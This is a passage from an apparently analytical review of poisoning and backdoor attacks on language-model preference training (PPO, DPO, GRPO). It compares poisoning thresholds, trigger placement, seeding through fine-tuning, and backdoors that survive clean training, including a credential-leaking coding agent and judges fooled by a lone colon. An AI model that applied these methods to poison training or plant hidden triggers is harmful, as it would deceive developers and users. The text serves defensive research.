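With randomly chosen pairs, their LLaMA-2 7B models needed about as much poison as Rando and Tramèr's PPO policies. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 1%, the average ratings ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 and showed little sign of a backdoor. At 4%, the average rose from 2.45 after two epochs to 3.48 after four. A threshold of this size can therefore arise even when the policy doesn't have to explore. More training strengthened the attack here too, so the success of a second PPO epoch need not have come from extra exploration.

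The paper's abstract gives a different impression, contrasting 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO. The DPO figure assumes an attacker who first trains a DPO model on clean data, then uses it to pick the most influential pairs to poison. After five epochs, poisoning 0.5% of pairs chosen this way produced an average rating of 3.42, almost the same as poisoning 4% chosen at random. The abstract therefore compares DPO with selected pairs to PPO with random ones.

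The benefit of choosing pairs may still reflect a real difference between the methods, since Rando and Tramèr's attacker gained nothing from a similar strategy at 0.5%. But sampling cannot have caused that failure, because the failure had already appeared in the reward model, which learns from a fixed dataset just as DPO does. The reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs was 49.1% with the selected pairs and 42.5% with random ones.

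These studies differ in their training settings and measures of harm, so comparing their thresholds is risky. Sanderson and colleagues' small model, for example, reached a 100% attack success rate with only 2% of its DPO pairs poisoned. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison because it used both DPO and PPO to train the same models on data poisoned in the same way. It focuses mainly on angry phrases as triggers but includes "SUDO" as a baseline. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to violent requests containing "SUDO", as judged by GPT-4.1.

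| Model | Poisoning rate | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10% | 80.0% | 70.3% |

If sampling strongly shielded the model, PPO should have fallen far behind DPO at the lower rate, but the gap was only four or five percentage points. The attack also appears to have worked at a fifth of Rando and Tramèr's threshold. This is partly because Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts. They found 8,578 of these in the harmlessness data, and one percent of the whole dataset is about 425 pairs, or 5% of the violent prompts. The trigger was therefore as common among the prompts the attacker was targeting as it was in Rando and Tramèr's first successful run. Concentrating the poison in this way may also explain why Rando and Tramèr's single-topic attack succeeded at 3%.

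The high success rates also overstate the trigger's effect. Dutta and colleagues do not separately report how often the models answered violent requests harmfully without a trigger. The closest substitute is a test that added angry phrases the "SUDO" models had not seen in training. After PPO at 1% poisoning, the two models still gave harmful answers to 42.0% and 43.7% of those prompts, so the trigger seems to have raised the rate of harmful answers by about 20 percentage points. The models had also trained on poisoned data for three epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO or PPO began. This could have taught them much of the backdoor in advance and made the two methods look more alike.

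This result is consistent with the claim that sampling shields a model from rare triggers. A policy that answers two in five violent prompts harmfully will produce plenty of rewarded rollouts whenever the trigger appears, so sampling does little to prevent it from learning the poisoned reward. But the result does rule out treating 5% as a safe level of contamination for PPO, since an attacker can poison a large share of one type of prompt while poisoning only a small share of the whole dataset.

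### Rare strings that the policy must write

Sampling should protect a model best when the rare part of the trigger is in the output, because the policy then has to write it. No published experiment appears to have tested this by running reinforcement learning against a poisoned reward model whose trigger is a rare output string.

Shen and colleagues completed the first half of such a test in an appendix to their work on inconsistent reward models. They put triggers in the responses of 1% of the training samples and labeled those responses as preferred. One trigger was a single word of praise and the other was a stock sentence complimenting the question. On test pairs where the response people had rejected contained a trigger, LLaMA-7B reward models scored that response higher 85.5% of the time with the word and 88.4% with the sentence, averaged over four datasets. Accuracy on clean pairs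 fell by less than one point.

Shen and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these backdoored reward models. Their reinforcement learning runs compared only a standard reward model with one trained to be more consistent. Even a run with their triggers would not have tested rare strings, because a chatbot may well open an answer by calling something a good question. The policy could probably have found the rewarded sentence by ordinary sampling.

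An attacker needs more access than Rando and Tramèr gave theirs to train a reward model to reward a rare string. Their annotator writes prompts but only chooses between two model-generated responses. If the model almost never writes the string, the annotator will almost never have a chance to reward it. This rarity protects the reward model during labeling, as it protects the policy during PPO. An attacker who can edit responses or publish a preference dataset does not face this limit. Shen and colleagues assume such an attacker, but they doubt that this level of control is realistic at institutions that guard their data carefully.

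Newer work on reinforcement learning does not fill this gap. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) extends backdoors to training with verifiable rewards, but the secret trigger is again in the prompt, and the target behavior is a harmful answer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) used GRPO to train models against a flawed answer checker. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8% in runs of 320 rollouts. No attacker planted the checker's flaws, and the rewarded mistakes were common from the start, so the result shows how fast training can amplify a frequent flaw but not whether it can amplify a rare one.

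*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) comes closer, since it uses reinforcement learning to make a model write a secret string. As a defense, a backdoored model proposes possible triggers and is rewarded according to how well each one sets off harmful behavior. The string is unusual, but the model saw it during the training that planted the backdoor. The reward also comes from testing the proposals on the poisoned model, not from a reward model trained on corrupted preferences. Success here would not show that a policy could find a string it had never seen.

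The best available evidence on rare outputs is Clay and colleagues' movie-quote experiment, in which the model that started at 0% stayed there. This supports the claim that sampling shields a model from rare triggers, but the experiment's exact-match reward gave no partial credit, and a poisoned reward model might. Shen and colleagues tested only complete triggers, so their results don't show whether part of a trigger would raise the score. Anyone with a backdoored reward model could check this without training a policy by scoring the same response with one, two or three tokens of the trigger added.

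## The case that attackers need only reward what the model already does

An attacker who can choose the target behavior doesn't have to pick a rare one. On this view, sampling protects a model from poisoned rewards that depend on rare triggers, but attackers can achieve many of their goals by rewarding properties that already vary among ordinary answers, such as length, tone and the companies they mention.

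### Why training learns common features at once

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, with lengths from 40 to 110 tokens in steps of 10, and the reward model slightly raises the score for each extra token. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the longest gets a coefficient of about +1.5 and the shortest about −1.5. All eight push the policy toward longer answers, and the same happens for nearly every prompt in the batch. By contrast, if a yes-or-no feature appears in one output in a thousand, fewer than one prompt in a hundred will have some answers with the feature and some without it.

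More generally, under the natural-gradient update described earlier, the average value of a feature f rises at the rate

covariance of f and the reward,

which measures how far high values of f go together with high scores. If the reward adds b points per unit of f and nothing else affects the score, this equals b times the variance of f. A yes-or-no feature has variance p(1 − p), which is about a millionth when the feature appears in one output in a million. Length varies widely from the start, so training on it has no slow phase to get through.

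A reward for length also gives partial credit, because a slightly longer answer earns slightly more. Once the average length has risen, the policy more often samples lengths it used to reach only rarely, and the reward can then reinforce those. Tone can work the same way if the reward model scores friendlier answers higher. A reward for a name is closer to all-or-nothing, so how fast training picks up the name depends on how often the policy already writes it.

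### Longer answers from reversed labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) made a language model write longer answers by changing only preference labels. Their attacker is an annotator who cannot edit the prompts or the responses. They chose length because providers usually charge by the token, so longer answers cost more.

Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which the shorter response was preferred. It keeps those where a clean reward model gives the two responses similar scores, so that reversing the label does little damage to the legitimate training. It then reverses the labels of the pairs with the largest difference in length. Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels in a public safety dataset, trained a reward model on it and ran PPO on LLaMA-7B. For comparison, they reversed the same number of labels at random among the pairs where the shorter response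 was preferred.

| Preference labels | Average answer length | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63.1 tokens | – | 7.4% |
| Random reversals | 73.5 tokens | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 tokens | 73.1% | 9.9% |

Answers grew 36% longer, although the reward model had changed only modestly. The clean reward model scored the longer response higher in 41.5% of test pairs and the poisoned one in 50.2%, so the poison had only canceled a lean toward shorter responses. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, the language model learned the backdoor only around the point where the reward model's preference had fully reversed. The comparison is loose because the responses in each test pair differ in safety as well as length, so the percentages don't isolate the effect of length. Still, a small shift in the reward seems able to change a model's behavior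 substantially when every batch contains responses whose rewards it affects.

Wang and colleagues' attack also had a minimum poisoning rate. It needed at least 3% to work, and at 1% the policy's answers were longer than the clean model's on fewer than half of the prompts. The policy can't have failed to learn because it rarely sampled long answers, since answers vary in length in every batch whatever the poisoning rate. The reward model's preference for length must have been too weak or absent. Because a feature that the policy samples constantly has a threshold almost as high as Rando and Tramèr's, their threshold of about 5% seems weaker evidence that rare sampling protects the policy.

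In a second experiment, the reward for length applied only to questions beginning with "How". The poisoned policy wrote a longer answer than the clean one for 70.15% of these questions and 54.37% of other prompts. The trigger word is common enough to appear in ordinary PPO prompts, so this attack, unlike Rando and Tramèr's, doesn't depend on the developer reusing the poisoned prompts.

The policy learned this distinction less sharply than the reward model did. On pairs without "How", the reward model preferred the longer response about as often as before (44.3%, up from 43.6%). Yet the policy's answers to those prompts grew from 62.3 to 71.1 tokens, an increase more than half as large as the one for "How" questions (65.3 to 80.8). The habit probably spread from "How" questions to other prompts, so an attacker who rewards a common behavior will find it hard to confine that behavior to the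 prompts they target.

Results were similar for LLaMA-13B and the 7B model, and for a run on Anthropic's harmlessness data. The attack was much weaker on OPT-6.7B, lengthening its answers by about six tokens. Wang and colleagues gave their attacker access to the entire preference dataset, which few real annotators would have. Random reversals need less of that access and still lengthened LLaMA-7B's answers by ten tokens. However, they also nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, which a developer would be more likely to notice.

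### A name in almost every answer

An attacker may care more about what answers say than about how long they are. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a chosen entity with a chosen sentiment. They tested 24 attacks, one for each combination of six entities (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell), two sentiments and two datasets. The datasets were the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, with about 44,000 preference pairs, and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), with about 349,000 pairs of Reddit replies.

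For each attack, another language model rewrote good answers to mention the entity, and the team added pairs in which the rewritten answer was labeled as preferred. The added pairs came to 4.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs and 1% of the SHP pairs. Some of them compared a positive mention of the entity with a negative one. Without these, the reward models learned to favor mentions of the entity but barely distinguished positive mentions from negative ones.

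The poisoned reward models scored the rewritten answers above the answers people originally preferred in 88% of pairs for HH-RLHF and 90% for SHP. Their accuracy on clean pairs stayed at about 72%, so here too an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the attack.

The policy was FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, trained with three rounds of best-of-32. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of wanted mentions rose from round to round and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, including 11 of the 12 with positive sentiment. In nine of those 11, the final model praised the entity in more than 95% of its answers. Only seven of the 12 attacks with negative sentiment succeeded, and the other five ended at 3% or less.

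However, it is not obvious that the model already praised Shell. Baumgärtner and colleagues also added the rewritten answers to the fine-tuning data, where they made up 2.3% of the examples for HH-RLHF and 5.1% for SHP. The starting policies therefore mentioned the entities more often than a clean model would have. The results show how quickly a poisoned reward can amplify a behavior that appears in a few percent of outputs, but part of that starting frequency came from the poisoned fine-tuning data.

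Baumgärtner and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of the fine-tuning data. They took outputs from the poisoned policies at each stage and used a clean reward model to select the best one for each prompt. After fine-tuning and after the first round, it selected few outputs that mentioned the entity, even though some candidates did and the poisoned reward model scored them higher. The clean model selected such outputs often only once most candidates mentioned the entity. The behavior's presence in the samples was therefore not enough, and the corrupted reward caused most of the amplification.

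That test didn't involve training a policy on the clean model's choices, so it doesn't measure what would happen over several rounds. The clean HH-RLHF reward model scored the rewritten answers above the originals in only 22% of pairs, but the SHP model, also trained without poisoned data, did so in 65%. Baumgärtner and colleagues still take the test as a reason to use separate sources for reward-model and fine-tuning data.

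### What the 5.3% threshold measures

Baumgärtner and colleagues also asked how often a model must mention an entity before the reward can amplify those mentions. Every attack succeeded when the fine-tuned model mentioned the entity with the sentiment the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time. They infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a clean model that already mentions the entity at least that often. If so, mentions that appear in fewer than about one in twenty outputs would be fairly safe from amplification by such an attacker.

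The inference fails because starting above 5.3% was sufficient for an attack to succeed, but not necessary. All twelve attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, but so did six of the twelve that started at or below it. The table lists the twelve attacks that started at or below 5.3%, and its last column shows how often the poisoned reward model scored the rewritten answer above the original preferred one.

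| Dataset | Entity and sentiment | After fine-tuning | After three rounds | Reward model prefers rewritten answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, positive | 3.1% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Planned Parenthood, negative | 2.4% | 75.2% | 91.9% |
| HH-RLHF | Antifa, negative | 1.9% | 55.7% | 82.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Shell, negative | 1.5% | 52.2% | 86.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Coca Cola, negative | 0.8% | 11.2% | 71.4% |
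| HH-RLHF | Pfizer, negative | 0.6% | 0.6% | 77.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Refugees, negative | 0.3% | 1.9% | 72.7% |
| SHP | Shell, negative | 5.3% | 3.0% | 91.6% |
| SHP | Coca Cola, negative | 3.8% | 2.8% | 87.1% |
| SHP | Coca Cola, positive | 3.2% | 6.1% | 94.0% |
| SHP | Refugees, negative | 3.0% | 16.4% | 88.4% |
| SHP | Planned Parenthood, negative | 2.7% | 1.2% | 80.4% |

The 5.3% threshold is the starting rate of a single attack, the negative Shell attack on SHP, which had the highest starting rate of the attacks that failed. Without that attack, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 3.8%. On HH-RLHF alone, every attack that started at 0.8% or above succeeded.

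The chance of sampling a mention of the entity also doesn't change abruptly at 5.3%. If each sample mentions the entity with that probability, a set of 32 contains at least one mention for about 82% of prompts. At 1%, it still does for about 28% of prompts, or some 11,000 in a dataset of 40,000, and the reward model can select a mention for each of them. Rarer behaviors start more slowly, but a few extra rounds can make up for that. The negative Coca Cola attack on HH-RLHF went from 0.8% to 1.1%, 4.1% and 11.2%, and it was still growing when training stopped.

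The failures on SHP look different. The rate for the negative Shell attack rose from 5.3% to 6.6%, then fell to 4.0% and 3.0%. If 5.3% of samples contained the mention, most prompts would have had at least one such answer among their 32 samples, but another answer usually scored higher. So a shortage of samples didn't cause this failure. The reward model had scored the rewritten answers higher in 91.6% of test pairs, but another language model had written those answers carefully, and the policy's own answers may have been clumsier. An answer in best-of-32 also has to outscore 31 others, while an answer in a test pair has to outscore only one.

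The 5.3% figure, though, probably measures mentions in top-ranked answers rather than in all samples. Baumgärtner and colleagues' text describes it as a share of the fine-tuned model's samples, but a figure caption and a footnote describe the same data as shares of top-ranked answers, the ones the reward model picked from each set. The second description fits the numbers better. Only 5.1% of the SHP fine-tuning examples mentioned the entity, yet the positive Shell attack had already reached 31.1% before the first round of training. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce six times as many mentions as the data contained, but a reward model choosing among 32 candidates easily could.

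If the second description is right, the threshold could be much lower when measured in ordinary samples. If a reward model always chose an answer that mentioned the entity when one was available, 5.3% of top-ranked answers would mention it even if the policy did so in only 0.17% of its samples. The real threshold probably lies between these two rates, because none of these reward models chose so consistently. A defender who found a name in 2% of a clean model's outputs and concluded that this was below the danger level could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

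The starting rate is also hard to separate from other causes. Ten of the twelve attacks that started above 5.3% used positive sentiment, and ten of the twelve that started at or below it used negative sentiment. Baumgärtner and colleagues also found that in all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model preferred the rewritten answers in at least 82.8% of pairs. Three of the six failed attacks fell below that threshold, so their failure may have had little to do with how rare the mentions were.

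Wang and colleagues ran a direct test that Baumgärtner and colleagues did not, combining a poisoned reward model with a clean starting policy, though they used a different feature. They reversed 5% of the labels to favor responses with more exclamation marks and left the fine-tuning data alone. After PPO, the frequency of exclamation marks was 76.31%, compared with 1.70% in a model trained on clean labels.

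This counterexample has two weaknesses. The 1.70% rate comes from a model that had already gone through clean PPO, so the starting policy may have used exclamation marks more often. An exclamation mark is also easier to fit into a sentence than a favorable remark about Shell. But the result agrees with the idealized curve from earlier, on which a behavior that starts at 1.7% takes a little under three times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5.3%. A strong enough reward or a long enough run can make up that difference.

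### Common habits that rewards amplified by accident

Developers have repeatedly trained habits into models by accident. These cases show how a flawed reward affects common features of a model's output when no attacker has chosen the data or tuned the method.

Length is again the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran PPO on LLaMA-7B models with three ordinary preference datasets. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (long answers to general questions), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations).

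To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after PPO within each bin. If PPO had improved answers in other ways, scores within a bin should have risen. These within-bin improvements accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, but 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

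Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the rate was 64% with the length formula and 63% with the learned reward model. The judges may favor long answers, which would inflate all these figures.

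The bias toward length in the underlying data was small. In such datasets, people preferred the longer response 58.9% of the time for HH-RLHF and 62.3% for SHP, according to Baumgärtner and colleagues. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with response length. An attacker who wants longer answers can build on a tendency that the data and the reward model already have.

PPO also moved the policy well beyond its starting behavior. On WebGPT and Stack, the lengths of answers before and after training barely overlapped. PPO reached lengths that the starting policy seldom produced by reinforcing the longer answers in batch after batch. A behavior's rarity at the start is therefore little protection against PPO learning it if a series of common, slightly higher-reward outputs leads up to it.

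In a second example, from reasoning models, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems but replaced the correct-answer check with faulty ones, including one that rewarded wrong answers and one that rewarded any answer in the right format. Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. With each of these two rewards, that share rose to around 90% within 15 training steps.

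When Shao and colleagues rewarded every response that contained the word "python", code appeared in more than 99% of answers after 20 steps. This resembles a poisoned reward for a string in the output, except that most outputs already contained the string. Several other models, including the Llama models and OLMo2-7B, never wrote code before training. Faulty rewards did not teach them to do so or meaningfully change how they reasoned.

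Code became more common even when a coin toss decided each answer's reward, eventually reaching 95.6%. Random rewards favor no behavior on average, so Shao and colleagues trace the increase to clipping, a feature of PPO and GRPO that limits how far one batch can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20%, the update stops reinforcing a rewarded token once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it because its probability can't exceed 1. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, the increase did not reliably appear, although results varied a lot between runs.

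If this explanation is right, the algorithm helps attackers who reward common behavior. Clipping lets likely tokens keep gaining probability and limits the gains of unlikely ones, whatever the reward. It also slows the growth of a rare behavior that the policy has already found, an effect the idealized curve leaves out.

The random-reward runs also raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, but later papers dispute what that gain means. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning the model had seen the test questions in earlier training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the rewards activate memorization shortcuts inside the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), which used training data that probably did not overlap with Qwen's, argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change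 how varied the outputs are and do not exploit any information in the reward. Under all three accounts, the reward taught the model nothing new, so the dispute does not weaken the case that attackers need only reward what the model already does.

Language models that act as judges have a similar weakness. Some developers have a model compare each answer with a reference solution and decide whether to reward it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that such judges often accept responses with no content. A lone colon can be enough, as can a stock opening that promises to solve the problem step by step.

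Many ordinary solutions begin with an opening like that, so a policy only has to stop early to earn the false reward. That makes the exploit much easier to find than a secret string of the same length. A published summary of Zhao and colleagues' work links these false rewards to collapsed policies in reinforcement learning. But what matters here is how often the policies produced empty answers before training, because an opening that appears in half of all answers may almost never appear on its own.

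### Whether common features make weak attacks

Someone who thinks on-policy sampling protects a model can reply that common features are poor targets for an attacker. People will notice if every answer gets longer or praises the same company, and neither change is as dangerous as a secret word that makes the model help with a crime.

Baumgärtner and colleagues' results partly support this. They concede that their attack can be too aggressive: the finished model may name the entity in almost every answer, even when the question is unrelated. A developer who read ten such answers would see the problem. Their attacks also failed more often when the goal was hostile. If damaging content tends to be less common in the model's initial outputs, and reward models are harder to train to favor it, an attacker who chooses an easier target also does less harm.

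But developers can notice a change without recognizing an attack. Several teams had seen answers get longer after RLHF before Singhal and colleagues studied the effect, and most had dismissed it as a side effect of PPO. An attacker who caused the same growth on purpose could have expected the same reaction. Wang and colleagues could measure a 36% increase because they had trained a second model on clean labels, and a developer with a poisoned dataset doesn't have those labels.

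Quality checks would not have revealed the poisoning either. GPT-4 rated Wang and colleagues' poisoned model as more helpful than the clean one on 17.8% of questions and less helpful on 11.6%, with ties on the rest. A clean reward model also scored the poisoned model's answers slightly higher on average. The rate of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, but a developer without the clean model for comparison might have attributed that to ordinary variation.

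Developers who notice the habit may still struggle to remove it. Singhal and colleagues tried several fixes, including tripling the KL penalty, penalizing long answers and dropping them from training. Every version that trained successfully still produced longer answers than the starting policy and earned less reward than standard PPO. Balancing the WebGPT preference pairs by length removed the reward model's correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Removing a poisoned feature can also remove much of the useful signal when the feature overlaps with something people legitimately value. Wang and colleagues tried only one defense, discarding the 5% of training pairs with the highest loss. This shortened the poisoned model's answers from 85.6 to 76.8 tokens but made harmful answers more frequent.

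The point about harm is stronger for length than for other common behaviors, because longer answers mostly just cost money. A model that recommends one company's products to millions of people, or speaks ill of a group of refugees, could do more damage than a backdoor that few people know how to use. However, Baumgärtner and colleagues counted mentions and did not test whether they would persuade anyone.

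More importantly, an attack can be dangerous without rewarding a rare output. An attacker can hide the trigger in the prompt, as Rando and Tramèr did, and reward a fairly common behavior when the trigger appears. The attack is then concealed, and the model produces the rewarded behavior often enough to learn from it, provided that the reinforcement learning prompts include the trigger. The reply therefore works only against attackers who reward a common feature regardless of the prompt.

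The remaining goals require the policy to write something it would almost never write by itself, such as a particular piece of malicious code. An attacker can't achieve these goals by rewarding longer answers or a friendlier tone. They would first have to make the behavior more common, as Baumgärtner and colleagues did for mentions of Shell by poisoning the fine-tuning data.

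## Planting the behavior in an earlier training stage

Supervised fine-tuning normally comes before reinforcement learning, and an attacker can use a few poisoned examples there to make a rare behavior more likely before the first rollout. This is called seeding, and it means the attacker doesn't have to wait for the policy to sample the behavior on its own before the corrupted reward can reinforce it.

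### Two attacks that fail separately

Sanderson and colleagues tested seeding on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. In the poisoned runs, they added a trigger, an ordinary sentence asking for honesty, to some of the harmful requests and replaced those requests' refusals with harmful answers. They then poisoned Anthropic's harmlessness data much as Rando and Tramèr had, but with this sentence as the trigger. They trained a reward model on the poisoned data and reused its prompts for PPO.

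The team inspected answers to 250 held-out harmful requests and measured the attack success rate as the share that complied. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave a rate above 90% before PPO. Without the trigger, the models still refused almost every request.

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned preference pairs | Attack success rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | near zero on all four models |
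| none | 5% | near zero |
| 2% | 5% | sharply higher on the three larger models, no effect on Qwen3 1.7B |

Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion, because a developer who tested either attack alone would conclude it was harmless. On Llama-3 8B, seeding with 0.5% of the refusals (about 22 examples) was enough for the poisoned reward to produce clearly more harmful answers to triggered prompts.

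The evidence that reward poisoning fails on its own is less clear than it appears in the table. The paper bases that claim on a grid of success rates that is captioned Qwen3 1.7B, but according to the text, this model resisted even the combined attack. If the caption is right, the grid can't show the combination succeeding. The evidence from a separate grid for Llama-3 8B is firmer, because a clean reward model scored triggered and untriggered answers differently only when both datasets contained poison.

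### Why the combination might work

The shortage of hits described earlier would explain this pattern. Poisoning 5% of the preference pairs puts about 2,100 triggered prompts into PPO. Suppose PPO samples one answer to each, and a policy with clean fine-tuning refuses 999 times in 1,000. That policy produces about two harmful answers per pass for the poisoned reward to reinforce. A seeded policy that complies 90% of the time starts out producing about 1,900. On this account, poisoned fine-tuning teaches the policy to give harmful answers, and the poisoned reward maintains that behavior during PPO.

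Sanderson and colleagues call the two attacks complementary and report the pattern, but they don't derive it from sampling or test this argument. Their Llama-3 8B grid comes close to a test because it varies the amount of seeding while keeping the share of poisoned preference pairs at 5%. But even the smallest amount of seeding had a clear effect, so the grid doesn't show the starting probability at which the poisoned reward stops working.

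Another of their experiments fits the sampling account. They gave Llama-3 8B one trigger during fine-tuning and a different one in the preference data, with 1% and 3% poisoning. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on the scores and the preference trigger had almost none. A policy that has learned to comply after one trigger may still refuse after another, in which case PPO samples few compliant responses to reward. The test is weak, however, because 3% poisoning was also too little in most of Rando and Tramèr's runs.

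The KL penalty offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve sampling. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the KL-regularized optimum shows a behavior more often than the starting policy only if the behavior is positively correlated with exponentially weighted reward among the starting policy's outputs. Seeding changes both those outputs and the policy toward which the penalty pulls. Sanderson and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3. By the earlier formula, a behavior that starts at one in a thousand then needs a bonus of about 2.1 points before the optimal policy shows it half the time. A behavior that starts at 90% would remain above half even if the reward model subtracted 0.6 points for it. A mildly corrupted reward could therefore preserve a planted behavior but fail to make a rare one common, even with unlimited sampling.

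The runs with clean PPO don't separate these explanations, because they removed both the corrupted reward and the triggered prompts. The PPO prompts came from the preference dataset, so removing the poison from that dataset also removed every triggered prompt. PPO therefore never penalized the policy for a harmful answer to a triggered prompt. The policy lost the behavior anyway, presumably because learning to refuse ordinary harmful requests carried over to requests with the trigger sentence added at the end. The KL penalty could not prevent this directly, since PPO computes it only on the prompts it uses. The combined attack put triggered prompts back in training, so the KL penalty again pulled the policy toward the seeded policy on those prompts. A run with triggered prompts and an uncorrupted reward would show how much the behavior's survival depends on the corrupted reward.

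Neither sampling nor the penalty explains why Qwen3 1.7B barely learned the backdoor from PPO. If seeding worked on it as it did on the other models, harmful answers were abundant when PPO began. Yet its answers to triggered and untriggered prompts remained nearly indistinguishable even with 10% of the preference pairs poisoned. The same model learned the backdoor well from DPO, so it is large enough to behave differently when the trigger appears. This is evidence against the capacity threshold that Sanderson and colleagues describe.

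The reward model may explain the smallest policy's result. The team built each clean reward model used for scoring from the same base model as the corresponding policy. If they built the poisoned ones the same way, the smallest policy also had the smallest reward model, which may have learned the reversed preference poorly. The training method is another possible cause. The team updated all of a model's parameters in SFT and DPO but used LoRA for PPO, which trains a small set of added parameters, and this might have limited the smallest model more than the others. Training on the 90% of prompts without the trigger could also have taught it to refuse even when the trigger was present. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) makes the general point, in a medical setting, that a policy can learn a missing behavior if it can sample it, but training won't necessarily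 reinforce that behavior.

### DPO before or instead of PPO

Preference poisoning alone did work under DPO, which learns from fixed text. The table gives the results for Qwen3 1.7B, which resisted the poisoning under PPO. The number of poisoned examples is an estimate that assumes DPO used the whole harmlessness dataset.

| Poisoned refusals in SFT | Poisoned DPO pairs | Poisoned examples in total | Attack success rate |
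|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | none | about 180 | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | about 640 | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | about 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | about 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | about 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues loosely describe the two contributions as additive. Seeding alone had no remaining effect after clean DPO, but it did reduce the amount of preference poison the attack needed. The model also reached a high success rate sooner with the split attack than with 1.5% poisoning in DPO alone.

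The split attack used about 30% fewer poisoned examples than the DPO-only attack, and the attack in the last row used the fewest of the four attacks that poisoned DPO pairs. The paper treats the first two as having equal budgets and the last as having a larger one because it adds percentages of datasets that differ in size by a factor of nine. The last attack's lower success rate therefore doesn't show that seeding is a poor use of an attacker's effort.

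DPO poisoning had only limited success in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), which poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs for Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B so that the models would express hostility toward AI when the topic came up. Both models had already gone through clean fine-tuning. The paper suggests that DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without necessarily making it likely. If so, that answer's starting probability can matter even when the dataset supplies the text. An unprompted opinion about AI may also be further from what these models normally write than a harmful answer was for Qwen3 1.7B.

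Sanderson and colleagues also ran SFT, DPO and PPO in sequence on Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, always with 5% reward poisoning in PPO. When they planted the behavior in SFT and then ran clean DPO, the behavior largely disappeared, and PPO with the poisoned reward did not restore it. When they poisoned the DPO stage instead, the behavior lasted through PPO. Poisoning all three stages also produced a strong attack.

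This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that clean alignment training merely deactivates a planted behavior. The evidence for that claim is that seeded models show the behavior after poisoned PPO but not after clean PPO. Those are separate runs from the same starting point, so they don't test whether the behavior can recover from clean training. The three-stage runs do test this, and PPO did not revive the behavior after a clean stage, though some trace may remain in the parameters. Running clean DPO before PPO may therefore protect a model, at least against an attacker who can poison only the fine-tuning data and the reward model.

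### Seeds that survive clean training

The protection depends on what models learn in the clean stage. In the experiments above, they learned to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of the planted behavior. Clean training on unrelated tasks gives much less protection.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who releases a backdoored model. The model was a programming agent that leaked credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. A developer then trained it on ordinary programming tasks, first with SFT and then with GRPO.

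| Model | As released | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor, and GRPO removed almost none of what remained. The GRPO reward gave full credit for fixing the software problem and partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. The tasks did not contain the trigger, so the reward had no direct effect on the planted behavior. In another test, with the trigger near the start of the task, the 30B model's rate of the planted behavior rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, and Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase would reproduce.

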